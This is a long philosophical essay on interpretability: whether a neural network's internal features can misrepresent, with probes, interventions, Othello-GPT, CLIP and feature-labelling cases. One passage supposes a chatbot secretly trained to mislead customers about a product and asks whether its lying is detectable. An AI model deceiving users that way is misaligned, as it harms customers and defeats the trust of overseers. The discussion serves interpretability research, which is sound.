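If a company deploys a chatbot to answer questions about animals, answering them is the chatbot's function, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. If one of its features helps by carrying information about horses, carrying that information is the feature's function. If the feature is active on a question about zebras and causes a wrong answer, the feature has misrepresented the question.

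Williams is responding partly to an objection Hurshman raised in 2024. The makers of an ordinary artefact usually know what its parts do, but nobody writes the parts of a neural network by hand. Hurshman argued that engineers therefore lack the beliefs they would need to give those parts functions.

Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. Williams argues that the minerals' function was to form the plates, because that is how they served the Romans' purpose. If so, a feature can have a function that nobody knows about.

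In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins described a weaker notion of function, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole, so a part cannot malfunction. Williams's version allows for malfunction because people want the system to do something in particular, so a part malfunctions when it does not make its characteristic contribution.

Selected functions allow for failure too. Williams prefers deployment functions mainly because they suit the aims of interpretability researchers, who want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build more useful models. These researchers usually care how a component contributes to what people use the model for now, which may differ from what training stabilised. They also don't have to reconstruct the model's training to identify deployment functions. On this view, even the randomly printed copy of Gemma could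 have states about horses once somebody used it to answer questions.

The choice is less clear when researchers want to predict failures. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to give honest advice, but someone has trained it to mislead customers about one product. The machinery that produces the misleading answers is malfunctioning if judged by its deployment function, but working correctly if judged by its training. Its training would better predict what the chatbot will do with the next customer. P1's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme whose members include Williams, still lists the role of users' and designers' intentions among its open questions.

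### The same feature in a second job

On Williams's account, a feature's content can change even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a riding school uses the image model to find pictures of horses. The feature makes 40 mistakes on the thousand images, because it misses 20 horses and is active on 20 cows. A farmer then uses an exact copy to detect any large animal on the road. If the horses and those 20 cows are the only large animals in the images, the feature now makes only 20 mistakes, because it still misses 20 horses but its activity on the cows counts as correct.

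This seems less strange for a tool than for a mind, since a doorstop can become a paperweight without physically changing. But a single running copy of the model could serve both customers at once, so the same activation on the same picture would be a mistake for the riding school and correct for the farmer. Williams could accept this and say that content is always relative to a deployment, and Egan already holds a similar view about glosses.

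Designers, deployers and users may also want different things from the same system, and the definition of a deployment function does not rank their aims. Ruyant's traveller uses the map of Lisbon to get around Brussels, so, read literally, the definition makes that one of the map's functions. Williams's second step prevents the worst result, since no street on the map helps anyone in Brussels and so none acquires a function there. In a chatbot, however, a single feature might help with many uses that the chatbot's makers never intended.

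Human purposes do not fully solve the disjunction problem either. The feature helps the farmer by carrying information about large animals, about horses, or about horses and cows at night, and all three descriptions are true. The farmer's purpose determines when the whole system has made a mistake, but not which description gives the feature's content. Williams needs a rule for choosing among them, much as Neander and Papineau did for the frog.

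### Whose mistake it is

A fuel gauge stuck on "full" is wrong because drivers rely on it, but nothing in the gauge depends on the reading being correct. If a feature's errors likewise depend only on people's purposes, they are the model's errors in the same sense that the stuck needle is the gauge's error. That is enough to identify a faulty component and repair it.

A claim that the model itself has got something wrong needs more than content assigned through people's explanations and uses. Buckner bases content on an agent's own ability to detect, from failed predictions, that it has represented the world incorrectly. The LessWrong essay *Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* makes the related suggestion that if a device has mechanisms that compensate for disturbances and so keep it directed at the same thing, those mechanisms imply a standard for when it is broken,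 even if no designer had one in mind. A gauge with no such mechanism can be wrong only by its users' standard.

### The realist's complaint

Realists hold that content is part of what explains behaviour, not just a way of describing the explanation. According to *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, Egan argues that explanatory content must be essential to a state and have a naturalistic basis, one that does not presuppose meaning. The paper defends realism with a neuroscience case study in which content is supposed to meet both requirements.

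Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that views like Egan's either fail to capture scientific practice or collapse into a position they were meant to avoid. The collapse might happen in two ways. If the facts about correlation and use nearly determine the right gloss, a realist can say that those facts are the content. If they barely constrain it, Egan's view comes close to saying that nothing in the brain represents anything.

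The pragmatic view may also lead to a regress. A scientist who interprets a state as being about horses must be able to think about horses. If the scientist's thoughts have content only relative to a gloss, someone else seems to be needed to supply that gloss, and so on without end. This makes the pragmatic view harder to defend for people than for language models, whose interpreters could have thoughts with content that doesn't depend on a gloss.

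In interpretability, the realist's complaint has most force when applied to deception. Whether a chatbot lied to a customer does not seem to depend on why somebody is investigating it. Egan could reply that the causal facts do not depend on the investigator's purpose either. Whatever investigators call an internal state, they can establish that it reliably tracked the truth, that later layers used it and that the answer went against it. A realist would say that this still does not show that the chatbot took the answer to be false.

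## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A state could carry a lot of information about horses even if no other part of the network used it. On most theories, such a state would not be about horses. Only the simplest informational theories don't require the information to be used. Use is also the first requirement that researchers can test directly in a network, through interventions.

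### Measuring information

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns requirements for representation that philosophers widely accept into tests for language models. She divides a network at a chosen layer into an encoder, which turns an input into an activation, and a decoder, which turns that activation into an output. On her account, the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs represents a property, because a single activation is informative only in contrast with others that might have occurred.

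Her Information criterion is that the pattern carries information about the property. She measures this by mutual information, as in the thousand-image example. Nobody can easily calculate mutual information for activations made up of thousands of numbers, but a probe provides a lower bound. Write *H*(*Z*) for the entropy of the property *Z*, which is the average uncertainty about it in bits, and *H*(*Z*|*h*) for the uncertainty that remains once the activation *h* is known. The probe's cross-entropy loss *L* is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. Then

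$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ \geq\ H(Z) - L$$

The inequality holds because a probe that gives exactly the right probabilities has an expected loss of *H*(*Z*|*h*), and any other probe has a higher one.

Half of the thousand images show horses, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Suppose a probe reads only the horse feature. It does best by giving horses a probability of 96% when the feature is active and 4% when it is not. Its loss is then

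$$L = -0.96\,\log_2 0.96 - 0.04\,\log_2 0.04 \approx 0.24$$

The activations therefore carry at least 0.76 bits about horses, which matches the earlier figure for the feature. An overconfident probe that outputs 99.9% and 0.1% sorts the images the same way, but its loss is about 0.40, which guarantees only 0.60 bits. A low loss shows that the information is there, but a high loss may only mean that the probe is bad at finding it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt in which an adult can surely follow any clues a child can, and may also follow clues the child can't.

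The Information criterion is easy to meet. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so no layer can carry more information about a property of the text than the text does. Activations also preserve most of the information in the input, as Harding notes, so a powerful enough probe could itself compute the property from them.

### Removing information

Harding's Use criterion requires that the system use the information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher removes the information from an activation, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse.

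Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read it. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the decoder. An intervention *a* counts as removing information about *Z* only if it makes every successful and plausible probe *g* less certain:

$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

The intervention must also leave the predictions of plausible probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. She tentatively suggests that plausible probes are linear and no larger than necessary, but leaves the full list of criteria open.

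The output must also get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If a researcher removes information about grammatical number, the split should move towards 50–50. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has damaged something else, and the model is still using the information about number.

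Existing methods only approximate this test. In iterative null-space projection, researchers train a linear probe, delete the directions it relies on, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear probe may still find the property afterwards. The deletion can also spill over. Suppose one probe reads number along direction *u*, another reads some other property along direction *w*, both directions have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Deleting *u* changes the second reading to

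$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - 0.6\,(u \cdot h)$$

If the readings were 5 for number and 2 for the other property, deleting the number direction changes the second reading to 2 − 3 = −1, so its probe may now give the opposite answer. Harding reports that Elazar and colleagues allowed for some of this by also deleting equally many random directions and comparing the effects.

A simpler method is to swap in the activation from another input that differs only in the property of interest. But such pairs are rare outside toy examples. The method also assumes the network correctly represents the property for the second input, which is part of what a researcher might want to find out.

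### One task or many

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. Strictly, they could show that a state represents horses for the task of continuing a veterinary textbook, but not that it represents horses in general. Yetman objects that limiting claims about representation to one task makes them less useful as explanations. A map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

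Yetman instead requires that using the information enables robust behaviour related to the property, and that the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. The Toronto map carries information about which inks the printer had, but its owner does nothing that depends on that information, so the map doesn't represent the printer's inks.

The two accounts seem closer than this objection suggests. Yetman accepts that behaviour is robust only over some range of tasks and environments, and that the right range depends on what one wants to explain. Harding, in turn, could choose a broad task. The objection still matters for experiments, because researchers usually test a feature on one kind of prompt. If removing Gemma's horse feature made the model worse at continuing the textbook but no worse at translating "horse" or answering questions about saddles, the label "horses" would suggest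 a wider role than the feature has.

### When decoding misleads

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect probes that learn a task themselves instead of relying on information in the model's internal states. As Harding describes the method, researchers give each word a random label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs, so "horse" might always have label 3 and "run" label 1. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Researchers then use only the types of probe that fail the control task.

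Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is easy to read, not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2021 on this point. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they learned. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. So a probe for horses that is right 97% of the time may be reading information that Gemma hardly uses.

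Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Hu and colleagues cite Ritchie and colleagues (2019) among those who warn that a variable can be decodable from brain activity without contributing to behaviour. Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode the category of the object a person was viewing from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of this activity predicted how people categorised the objects.

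Rigotti and colleagues (2013) could still decode task features from prefrontal cortex activity after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. So if researchers delete only a network's most selective neurons and its behaviour doesn't change, the network may still be using the same information from other neurons. This supports Harding's demand that every plausible probe should become less certain after a deletion.

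### Othello-GPT

Research on Othello-GPT shows how much probes and interventions can establish together. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows where the discs are, but finding their current colours requires working through all the flips.

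Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model on 20 million randomly generated legal games of Othello. Its top-rated move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They trained a second model on games using only three of the four possible opening moves. It still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games, so memorising games can't explain the result.

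Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself. The untrained network provides some evidence against this, because its activations also preserve information about the moves, yet nonlinear probes on them were wrong about a quarter of the time. But training might have put the moves into a form from which a probe can compute the board more easily.

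Interventions provided stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activation until the probe classified that square as a different colour. They repeated this after each later layer. They then compared the model's top *N* moves with the *N* moves that were legal on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. They also tested boards that no legal game could produce.

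In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found a simpler method. They trained linear probes to say whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). To change a square, they added the probe's direction to the activation at each layer. The first two rows below are from the original study and the last two are from the later one.

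| Change to the board | Average errors without the intervention | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the original interventions as strong evidence that the model uses an internal proxy for the board. That seems right, because the outputs changed in the way the rules of Othello require, even on boards the model could not have seen in training because no legal game reaches them.

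The later study also corrected the label. At best, linear probes were right 75% of the time about black and white but 99.6% of the time about "mine" and "yours". Simple arithmetic explains how this is possible. Write +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and write +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

$$\text{mine} = \text{colour} \times \text{turn}$$

where +1 means "mine" and −1 means "yours". If the model stores "mine" and the turn along separate directions, recovering the colour requires multiplying them. A linear probe can only add, whereas a nonlinear probe can approximate the multiplication. So the nonlinear probes may have done the last step themselves, although the model had done the harder work of tracking the flips.

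*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports this. It compares each linear probe with a baseline probe that is given only where the players placed discs, without any flips. For black and white, the baseline was about 76% accurate, so the activation probe's 74.5% is not evidence that the activations encode more than disc placement. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline was about 80% accurate, while the activation probe reached 98.6%.

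The interventions on colour had worked even though "colour" was the wrong label. When Black is about to move, making a disc black and making it "mine" are the same change, so both descriptions predict the same legal moves. The evidence supports "mine" because a single direction works on both players' turns. Adding it makes a disc black when Black is about to move and white when White is about to move.

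Nanda and colleagues also examined how the model computes the board. Some of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, attend only to every other move, and this separates one player's moves from the other's. The model also has directions for the discs that the latest move flips. When they scored the model's moves as if such a disc had not flipped, subtracting its direction reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

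But the model's internal board explains only part of how it chooses moves. From around move 30, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first had the whole board right. Altering the internal board in these late positions still changed the moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways of finding legal moves, and that some need only part of the board when few squares are empty.

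Other models seem to learn the board as well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features for the board.

It is less clear whether a probe finds the only directions that matter. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that deleting a probe's directions for each square at one layer reduced the accuracy of a newly trained linear probe from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance. This suggests that the layer contains no second linear copy of the board. But *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of models trained on more than one version of the game, found that directions from a probe for one version could alter the board in another version almost as well as that version's own directions, even when the two sets were only moderately similar. A direction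 can therefore work in an intervention without being exactly the one the model uses.

### Interventions that mislead

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that an intervention along a direction can succeed even if the network does not normally use that direction. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, *x* and *y*. The number *x* is 1 for passages about horses and 0 for others, but no later layer uses it. The number *y* is always 0 in practice, but a higher value would make later layers raise the score of the word "horse". Neither number normally affects whether the model writes about horses.

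Now suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. A horse passage has the activation (1, 0) and a passage about tax has (0, 0). Copying the horse passage's component along the diagonal into the tax passage gives

$$(0,0) + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

Because *y* is now 0.5, the model becomes more likely to write "horse". The information comes from *x* and the effect from *y*, yet the direction seems to pass both of Harding's tests, because it distinguishes horse passages from others and changing it affects the output. A researcher could detect the problem by comparing this result with that of copying the whole activation, which would have no effect because *y* would stay at 0.

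Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even good explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The arithmetic above still holds, but the reply casts doubt on how often real experiments go wrong in this way. The problem seems unlikely to explain the Othello-GPT results, because dormant directions would have to produce the correct legal moves for many squares and boards.

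Allowing more complicated mappings creates another problem. Some researchers write down an algorithm that a network might be following, map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and check that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, this test can succeed for any network and any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment it succeeded perfectly on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. As with Newman's objection to structural correspondence, success means little unless something limits the mapping. Harding's choice of plausible probes therefore affects the result. Linear probes alone may miss information that later layers use, but if any probe is allowed, the test no longer distinguishes what the network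 computes from what the probe computes.

Sparse autoencoders can mislead in a similar way. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied them to networks with random weights. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that automatically generated labels can score highly even on random structure. The score measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active on new text. Even a random network preserves some information about its input words, so it could easily have a feature that is active on the word "horse". A high-scoring label is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything about horses.

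Interventions can also fail to reveal real use, because a network may compensate for what researchers remove. Hu and colleagues report that when Rushing and Nanda deleted attention heads in a 2024 study, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at the fifth layer, and the sixth layer flipped it back. The change lasted only because they repeated it at the later layers. A single intervention might have suggested that the model didn't use the board.

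A related problem arises in neuroscience. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finches' song. Briefly silencing this region disrupted the song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to it recovered. The immediate disruption occurred partly because silencing the region disturbed others downstream, so it can't be attributed to that region alone.

### From relevance to role

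In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by the kind of causal evidence they need, using a model's refusals as an example. A probe can show that an activation is associated with refusal. Changing the activation can show that it affects how often the model refuses, at least on the prompts tested. Neither result establishes a counterfactual claim about what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards. Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt, which they can't do with a brain, but they still have to decide what else to hold fixed.

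An analysis of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That count depends partly on how one reads words such as "encodes", which were classed as strong claims. The analysis acknowledges that researchers may use such words by convention and mean something weaker.

On their view, a direction that reliably steers a model is a means of controlling it. For example, switching on the pirate features changed Gemma's answers, but this doesn't establish that Gemma normally uses those features to represent pirates. The features might combine several concepts, or work through a pathway that ordinary text never activates. It would help to show that the same features have similar effects in very different contexts and affect little else.

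Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it affects the behaviour. To find its role, researchers have to say what operation it performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, what will change, and what will stay the same. The work on Othello-GPT partly does this. The hypothesis that a direction stands for a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is predicts which squares will become legal moves after an intervention, and that the effect on colour will reverse when the turn passes to the other player.

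A newer method, the Jacobian lens, interprets a state by its effects from the start. A Jacobian is a table of how much a very slight change in each input of a function would change each output. The lens measures the causal effect of an activation on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is ready to put into words (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) use the lens to find a part of a model's processing that they compare to the small share of brain activity that people can report and reason with deliberately. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in their commentary on this work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these states in a band of intermediate layers.

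A probe is trained to predict labels that researchers supply, whereas the lens relies on what the later layers tend to do with a state. The lens is therefore less likely to pick up information that the model ignores. But it relies on an average effect, which may differ from the effect in a particular case, and it might miss states that the model uses without preparing to say anything in particular. Also, a state that makes the word "horse" more likely might only be preparation for saying "horse".

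### Why use does not fix content

Suppose the image model's horse feature passes every test. Later layers read it, switching it off stops the model from answering "horse", and no other component compensates. The model then uses the feature's correlation with horses, and researchers can use the feature to predict and control the model's answers. But the feature could still mean either "horse" or "horse or cow at night". The two properties agree on 980 of the thousand images, so an intervention that removes information about one will almost certainly remove information about the other. Harding suggests testing correlated properties on inputs where they differ, and accepts that if nobody can separate them, it may be indeterminate which one the state represents.

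Here the properties differ only on the 20 cows at night. Suppose switching off the feature on those images changes the model's answer from "horse" to "cow". If the feature means "horse", it was wrong about the cows, and the intervention removed the mistake. If it means "horse or cow at night", it was right, and the mistake arose in the later layers, which used it as a sign of horses alone. The intervention has the same effect on either reading. On a teleosemantic theory, the correct reading would depend on which responses training favoured, and on Williams's theory of deployment functions, it would depend on what people use the model for. Interventions on the finished network can't establish either of these.

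## Can an internal state be wrong by the model's own standard?

If an image model's horse feature is active on a cow at night, either the feature is wrong or researchers have mislabeled it. Switching the feature off or collecting more activations doesn't show which. The labels "horse" and "horse or cow at night" are both consistent with every activation, because the first counts activations on cows at night as errors and the second counts them as correct. Choosing the label that implies the fewest errors doesn't help either, because the label "whatever activates this feature" implies that the feature can never be wrong.

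Researchers may also have mistaken some other internal state for the model's representation, which a commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* calls mismeasurement. A sparse autoencoder has its own training objective, so it might learn a feature that is active on both cats and raccoons even though the network's own cat detector doesn't mistake raccoons for cats. The same commenter notes that later layers may correct a detector's errors, so an error in the detector isn't necessarily an error of the whole model.

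### What training optimised the state for

In their April 2025 dialogue, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, and Steve Petersen, who works on philosophy, try to explain the problem of misrepresentation to interpretability researchers. They argue that methods based on correlation will misdescribe any state that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a researcher finds the network's true horse state, and it is also active on some cows because the network misrepresents them as horses. If the researcher is looking for a state that is active only on horses, this one will seem to have several unrelated meanings, and the researcher might reject it and keep looking for a cleaner one.

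Petersen doubts that a language model's false statements are the kind of error philosophers want, which is error by the model's own standard. If a model writes that the earth is flat, people can call that false, but they can say the same of a mistake in Wikipedia, which is wrong only by its readers' standards. The model may have made no error by its own standard if it predicted the next token well.

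Wentworth puts the teleosemantic answer in machine-learning terms. Training may have optimised a state to be active exactly when a horse is present, without fully succeeding. Researchers would therefore have to study the selection pressures in training as well as what the state does now. Wentworth offers this as one approach, not necessarily the right one.

One commenter objects that a cow at night may never have appeared in the state's history, so nothing selected against responding to one. This is a good objection, because in the earlier gradient calculation only the images of cows favoured "horse" over "a horse or a cow at night" as the content. Without them, every image that strengthened the feature showed a horse, which fits both contents.

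The commenter suggests using future selection instead. Suppose someone calls a cow a horse, and a friend points out the horns. On this view, if the person then stops responding to such cows that way, the original response was a malfunction. But a network whose weights no longer change undergoes no such selection, so none of its states could malfunction. If its developers might retrain it, whether the feature is wrong today would depend on what they do next month, which seems odd.

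### Whether the state leads to bad predictions

Another commenter prefers a test that doesn't mention function. The state is mistaken if it causes bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight will reveal. An observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong, but one who gives even odds to brown fur and to black-and-white patches may well have a state that means "horse or cow at night".

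This test seems well suited to models trained to predict what comes next, because the next token or video frame provides a standard without anyone having to label it. For example, suppose a video model's horse feature is active on equal numbers of horses and cows in the dark. If the model gives each animal a probability of 50%, its average loss is 1 bit. If it always gives "horse" 95%, its average loss is

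$$-0.5\,\log_2 0.95 - 0.5\,\log_2 0.05 \approx 2.2 \text{ bits}$$

The extra 1.2 bits are the cost of treating the feature as a sign of horses alone.

But the bad prediction may not come from an error in the feature. If the feature means "horse or cow at night" and later layers treat it as meaning "horse", then when the input is a cow at night, the state is correct but the prediction is still bad. The commenter could reply that a state's meaning is whatever it leads the system to predict. That would be close to Millikan's view that content depends on the state's consumer, and anyone who bases content on what produces the state would disagree.

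Some states may also be useful because they give false alarms. One suggestion in the comments is to train toy models in which an imperfect detector is the best one available. Suppose missing a horse costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and let *p* be the probability that a blurred image shows a horse. If the detector is active, the expected cost is 1 − *p*, and if it is inactive, the expected cost is 9*p*. The detector should therefore be active whenever

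$$1 - p < 9p, \quad \text{that is, whenever } p > 0.1$$

A model may have an internal state that activates for horses but also often activates when no horse is present. If later layers treat its activations only as warnings, the state seems to mean "possible horse", and these false alarms aren't errors. They are errors if later layers treat each activation as conclusive, because the state then seems to mean "horse". In a toy model, researchers would know the noise level and the penalties for misses and false alarms, so they could check how far the later layers allow for false alarms.

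### Correcting the state

Harding proposes testing for error experimentally. Her third criterion for representation, after information and use, is that an activation could at least in principle misrepresent a property, rather than just fail to represent it. An activation misrepresents a property when the overall pattern of activations carries information about that property, but later layers use this particular activation as a sign of something false.

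In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT, an older language model from Google, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher needs what Harding calls a "modify" intervention, which moves the activation towards a chosen answer *q*. As with her test for use, probes stand in for the later layers. For every successful and plausible probe *g*, the intervention *a* must satisfy

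$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, g(a(h))) < D_{KL}(q \,\|\, g(h))$$

where *h* is the original activation and *D*ₖₗ measures how far the probe's probabilities are from *q*. The intervention must also leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged. A "correct" intervention is one in which *q* is the true answer, here that "waltzes" is a noun. The activation misrepresents the property if correcting it improves the output in an expected way. BERT should therefore give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. The researcher can repeat the test at different layers to look for the source of the mistake.

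The requirement is weak because erasing information can satisfy it. When the true answer is certain, *D*ₖₗ is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives that answer. For a cow at night, a probe that reads the horse feature gives "not a horse" a probability of only 4%, so the distance is 4.6 bits. Raising that probability to 50% reduces the distance to 1 bit and counts as a correction, though it only erases the information. The same change would satisfy Harding's requirement for removing information. The evidence would be more convincing if pushing the probe towards "not a horse" improved the answer more than erasing the information did.

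The researcher also has to choose which property the feature is supposed to represent. If the property is "horse", the feature is wrong on these images of cows at night, and correcting it may well repair the output. But the feature could instead represent "horse or cow at night", in which case it is right and there is nothing to correct. The experiment can't rule this out, so it can show only that the feature is wrong if it represents horses.

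Harding's standard of error also comes from the task, and not necessarily from the model. She stipulates the task so that her test doesn't depend on whether models have content independently of human interpretation. One could use the training objective as the task and call that the model's own standard, but Harding points out that language models are often trained in several stages with different objectives, and that people use them for tasks that none of those stages explicitly optimised for.

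### Whether error is needed to diagnose representation

Yetman does not make misrepresentation a condition for representation. Harding does, partly because misrepresentation should help explain a system's failures, just as representation helps explain its successes. Yetman replies that neither is enough to explain an outcome, which also depends on how the system uses the representation. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can get by with a map that is accurate only about the highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't misrepresent, since nobody can know something false.

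The maps show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible. Both maps meet it, and the second is wrong about most of Toronto whichever roads its owner takes. The point about knowledge isn't decisive either. A belief that counts as knowledge can't turn out false, but it is still the kind of state that can be false, just as a winning lottery ticket is the kind of thing that could have lost.

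Yetman seems right that researchers can recognise a representation before they find any errors in it, just as someone can recognise a map of Toronto without finding a misplaced street. But Yetman's conditions for content are weak. The information condition requires only that the state carry some information about a property, and the horse feature carries information about both horses and "horses or cows at night". Yetman deliberately leaves open what language models represent, and settling that question requires some way to determine which activations are errors.

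The gap between accuracy and success is also a problem for Harding's test. Suppose later layers have learned to discount the horse feature in dark images, so the model correctly answers "cow" even when the feature is active. Correcting the feature wouldn't improve the answer, so by Harding's definition the feature doesn't misrepresent anything. But it seems just as reasonable to say the feature was wrong and the later layers compensated for it.

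### An apple labelled "iPod"

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Some of its neurons responded to very different forms of the same subject. One responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. When the researchers showed CLIP a Granny Smith apple, it gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6%. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7% and "Granny Smith" 0.1%.

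Those percentages describe the model's answer, so they don't show that any one neuron was wrong. A neuron that responds to both iPods and their written name would have responded correctly to this picture of an apple, because the picture contained the name.

CLIP's training supports this broader content. An online picture that contains the word "iPod" probably has a caption about iPods, so responding to the word would have helped CLIP match pictures to captions. The mistake seems to arise when people use CLIP for a different task, naming the main object in a picture. Researchers could check this by giving CLIP the caption "an apple with a label that reads iPod" as an option. If CLIP scored that caption higher than "an iPod", it would have distinguished the word from the object, and the mistake would be due mainly to the captions it had to choose from.

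### A familiar name

The second case involves a language model that makes up answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the findings. By default, a circuit leads the model to say that it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question concerns someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress that circuit. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the model declines to answer. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, it claimed that Batkin plays chess.

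The features can also misfire without an intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal, but that the model hadn't learned enough about his work to recall a paper.

This is the best candidate for error among the three cases because the features help determine whether the model answers. If they represent "I can answer this", they were wrong about the question. If they represent "this name is familiar", they were right, and the mistake was to treat familiarity as enough to answer. The familiar-name explanation fits the second reading at least as well as the first. The intervention on Batkin shows that the features affect refusal, which both readings predict.

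Harding's correction would involve reducing the features' activity on the Karpathy question and checking whether the model admits it doesn't know the answer. That would improve the output, but it would probably also cause refusals on questions the model can answer. Changing related directions in Gemma 2, for example, can make the model refuse questions about entities it knows. A more informative test would keep the name fixed and change the question. If the features are equally active when the model is asked for Karpathy's profession, which it knows, and for one of his papers, which it doesn't, they probably track the name. If they are usually less active on questions the model can't answer, and the Karpathy question is an exception, error is the better explanation.

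It is also somewhat uncertain which internal state carries the content. Lindsey and colleagues found the features using a separate network trained to imitate parts of the model, and grouped related features by hand. Interventions on the original model make it unlikely that the features are only artefacts, but they don't show that each group corresponds to a single state.

### Coffee and coffins

In the third case, a feature labelled "references to coffee" is also active on "coffin". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found it at layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, using the Llama Scope autoencoders. Given the prompt "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", the model normally wrote about a coffin. When they suppressed the feature with a steering coefficient of −20, the model used words such as "casket" instead.

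If the feature had misrepresented the coffin as coffee, suppressing it should have removed the confusion and left "coffin" in place. Instead, the word disappeared while the subject stayed the same. This suggests that the feature concerns the string "coff", as Ronge and colleagues conclude. A layer 18 feature labelled as being about Morocco behaves similarly. It is also active on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affects words containing "mor". In both cases the evidence favours a different, broader content than the automated label gives, so the error is in the label and the model has made no mistake about coffins.

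Not every bad label has such a simple replacement. Another layer-18 feature, labelled as relating to hazards or influential experiences, is also active on "exposure" in photography. Ronge and colleagues suggest that it may combine several concepts, that the label may be wrong, or that steering may have failed. At layer 15, a feature labelled as relating to climate change is active on 96.67% of tokens. The model almost certainly doesn't mistake nearly everything it reads for climate change. The autoencoder may have isolated a component that doesn't match any single state the model uses, or the label may be badly wrong. We can't tell from the activations alone which explanation is right.

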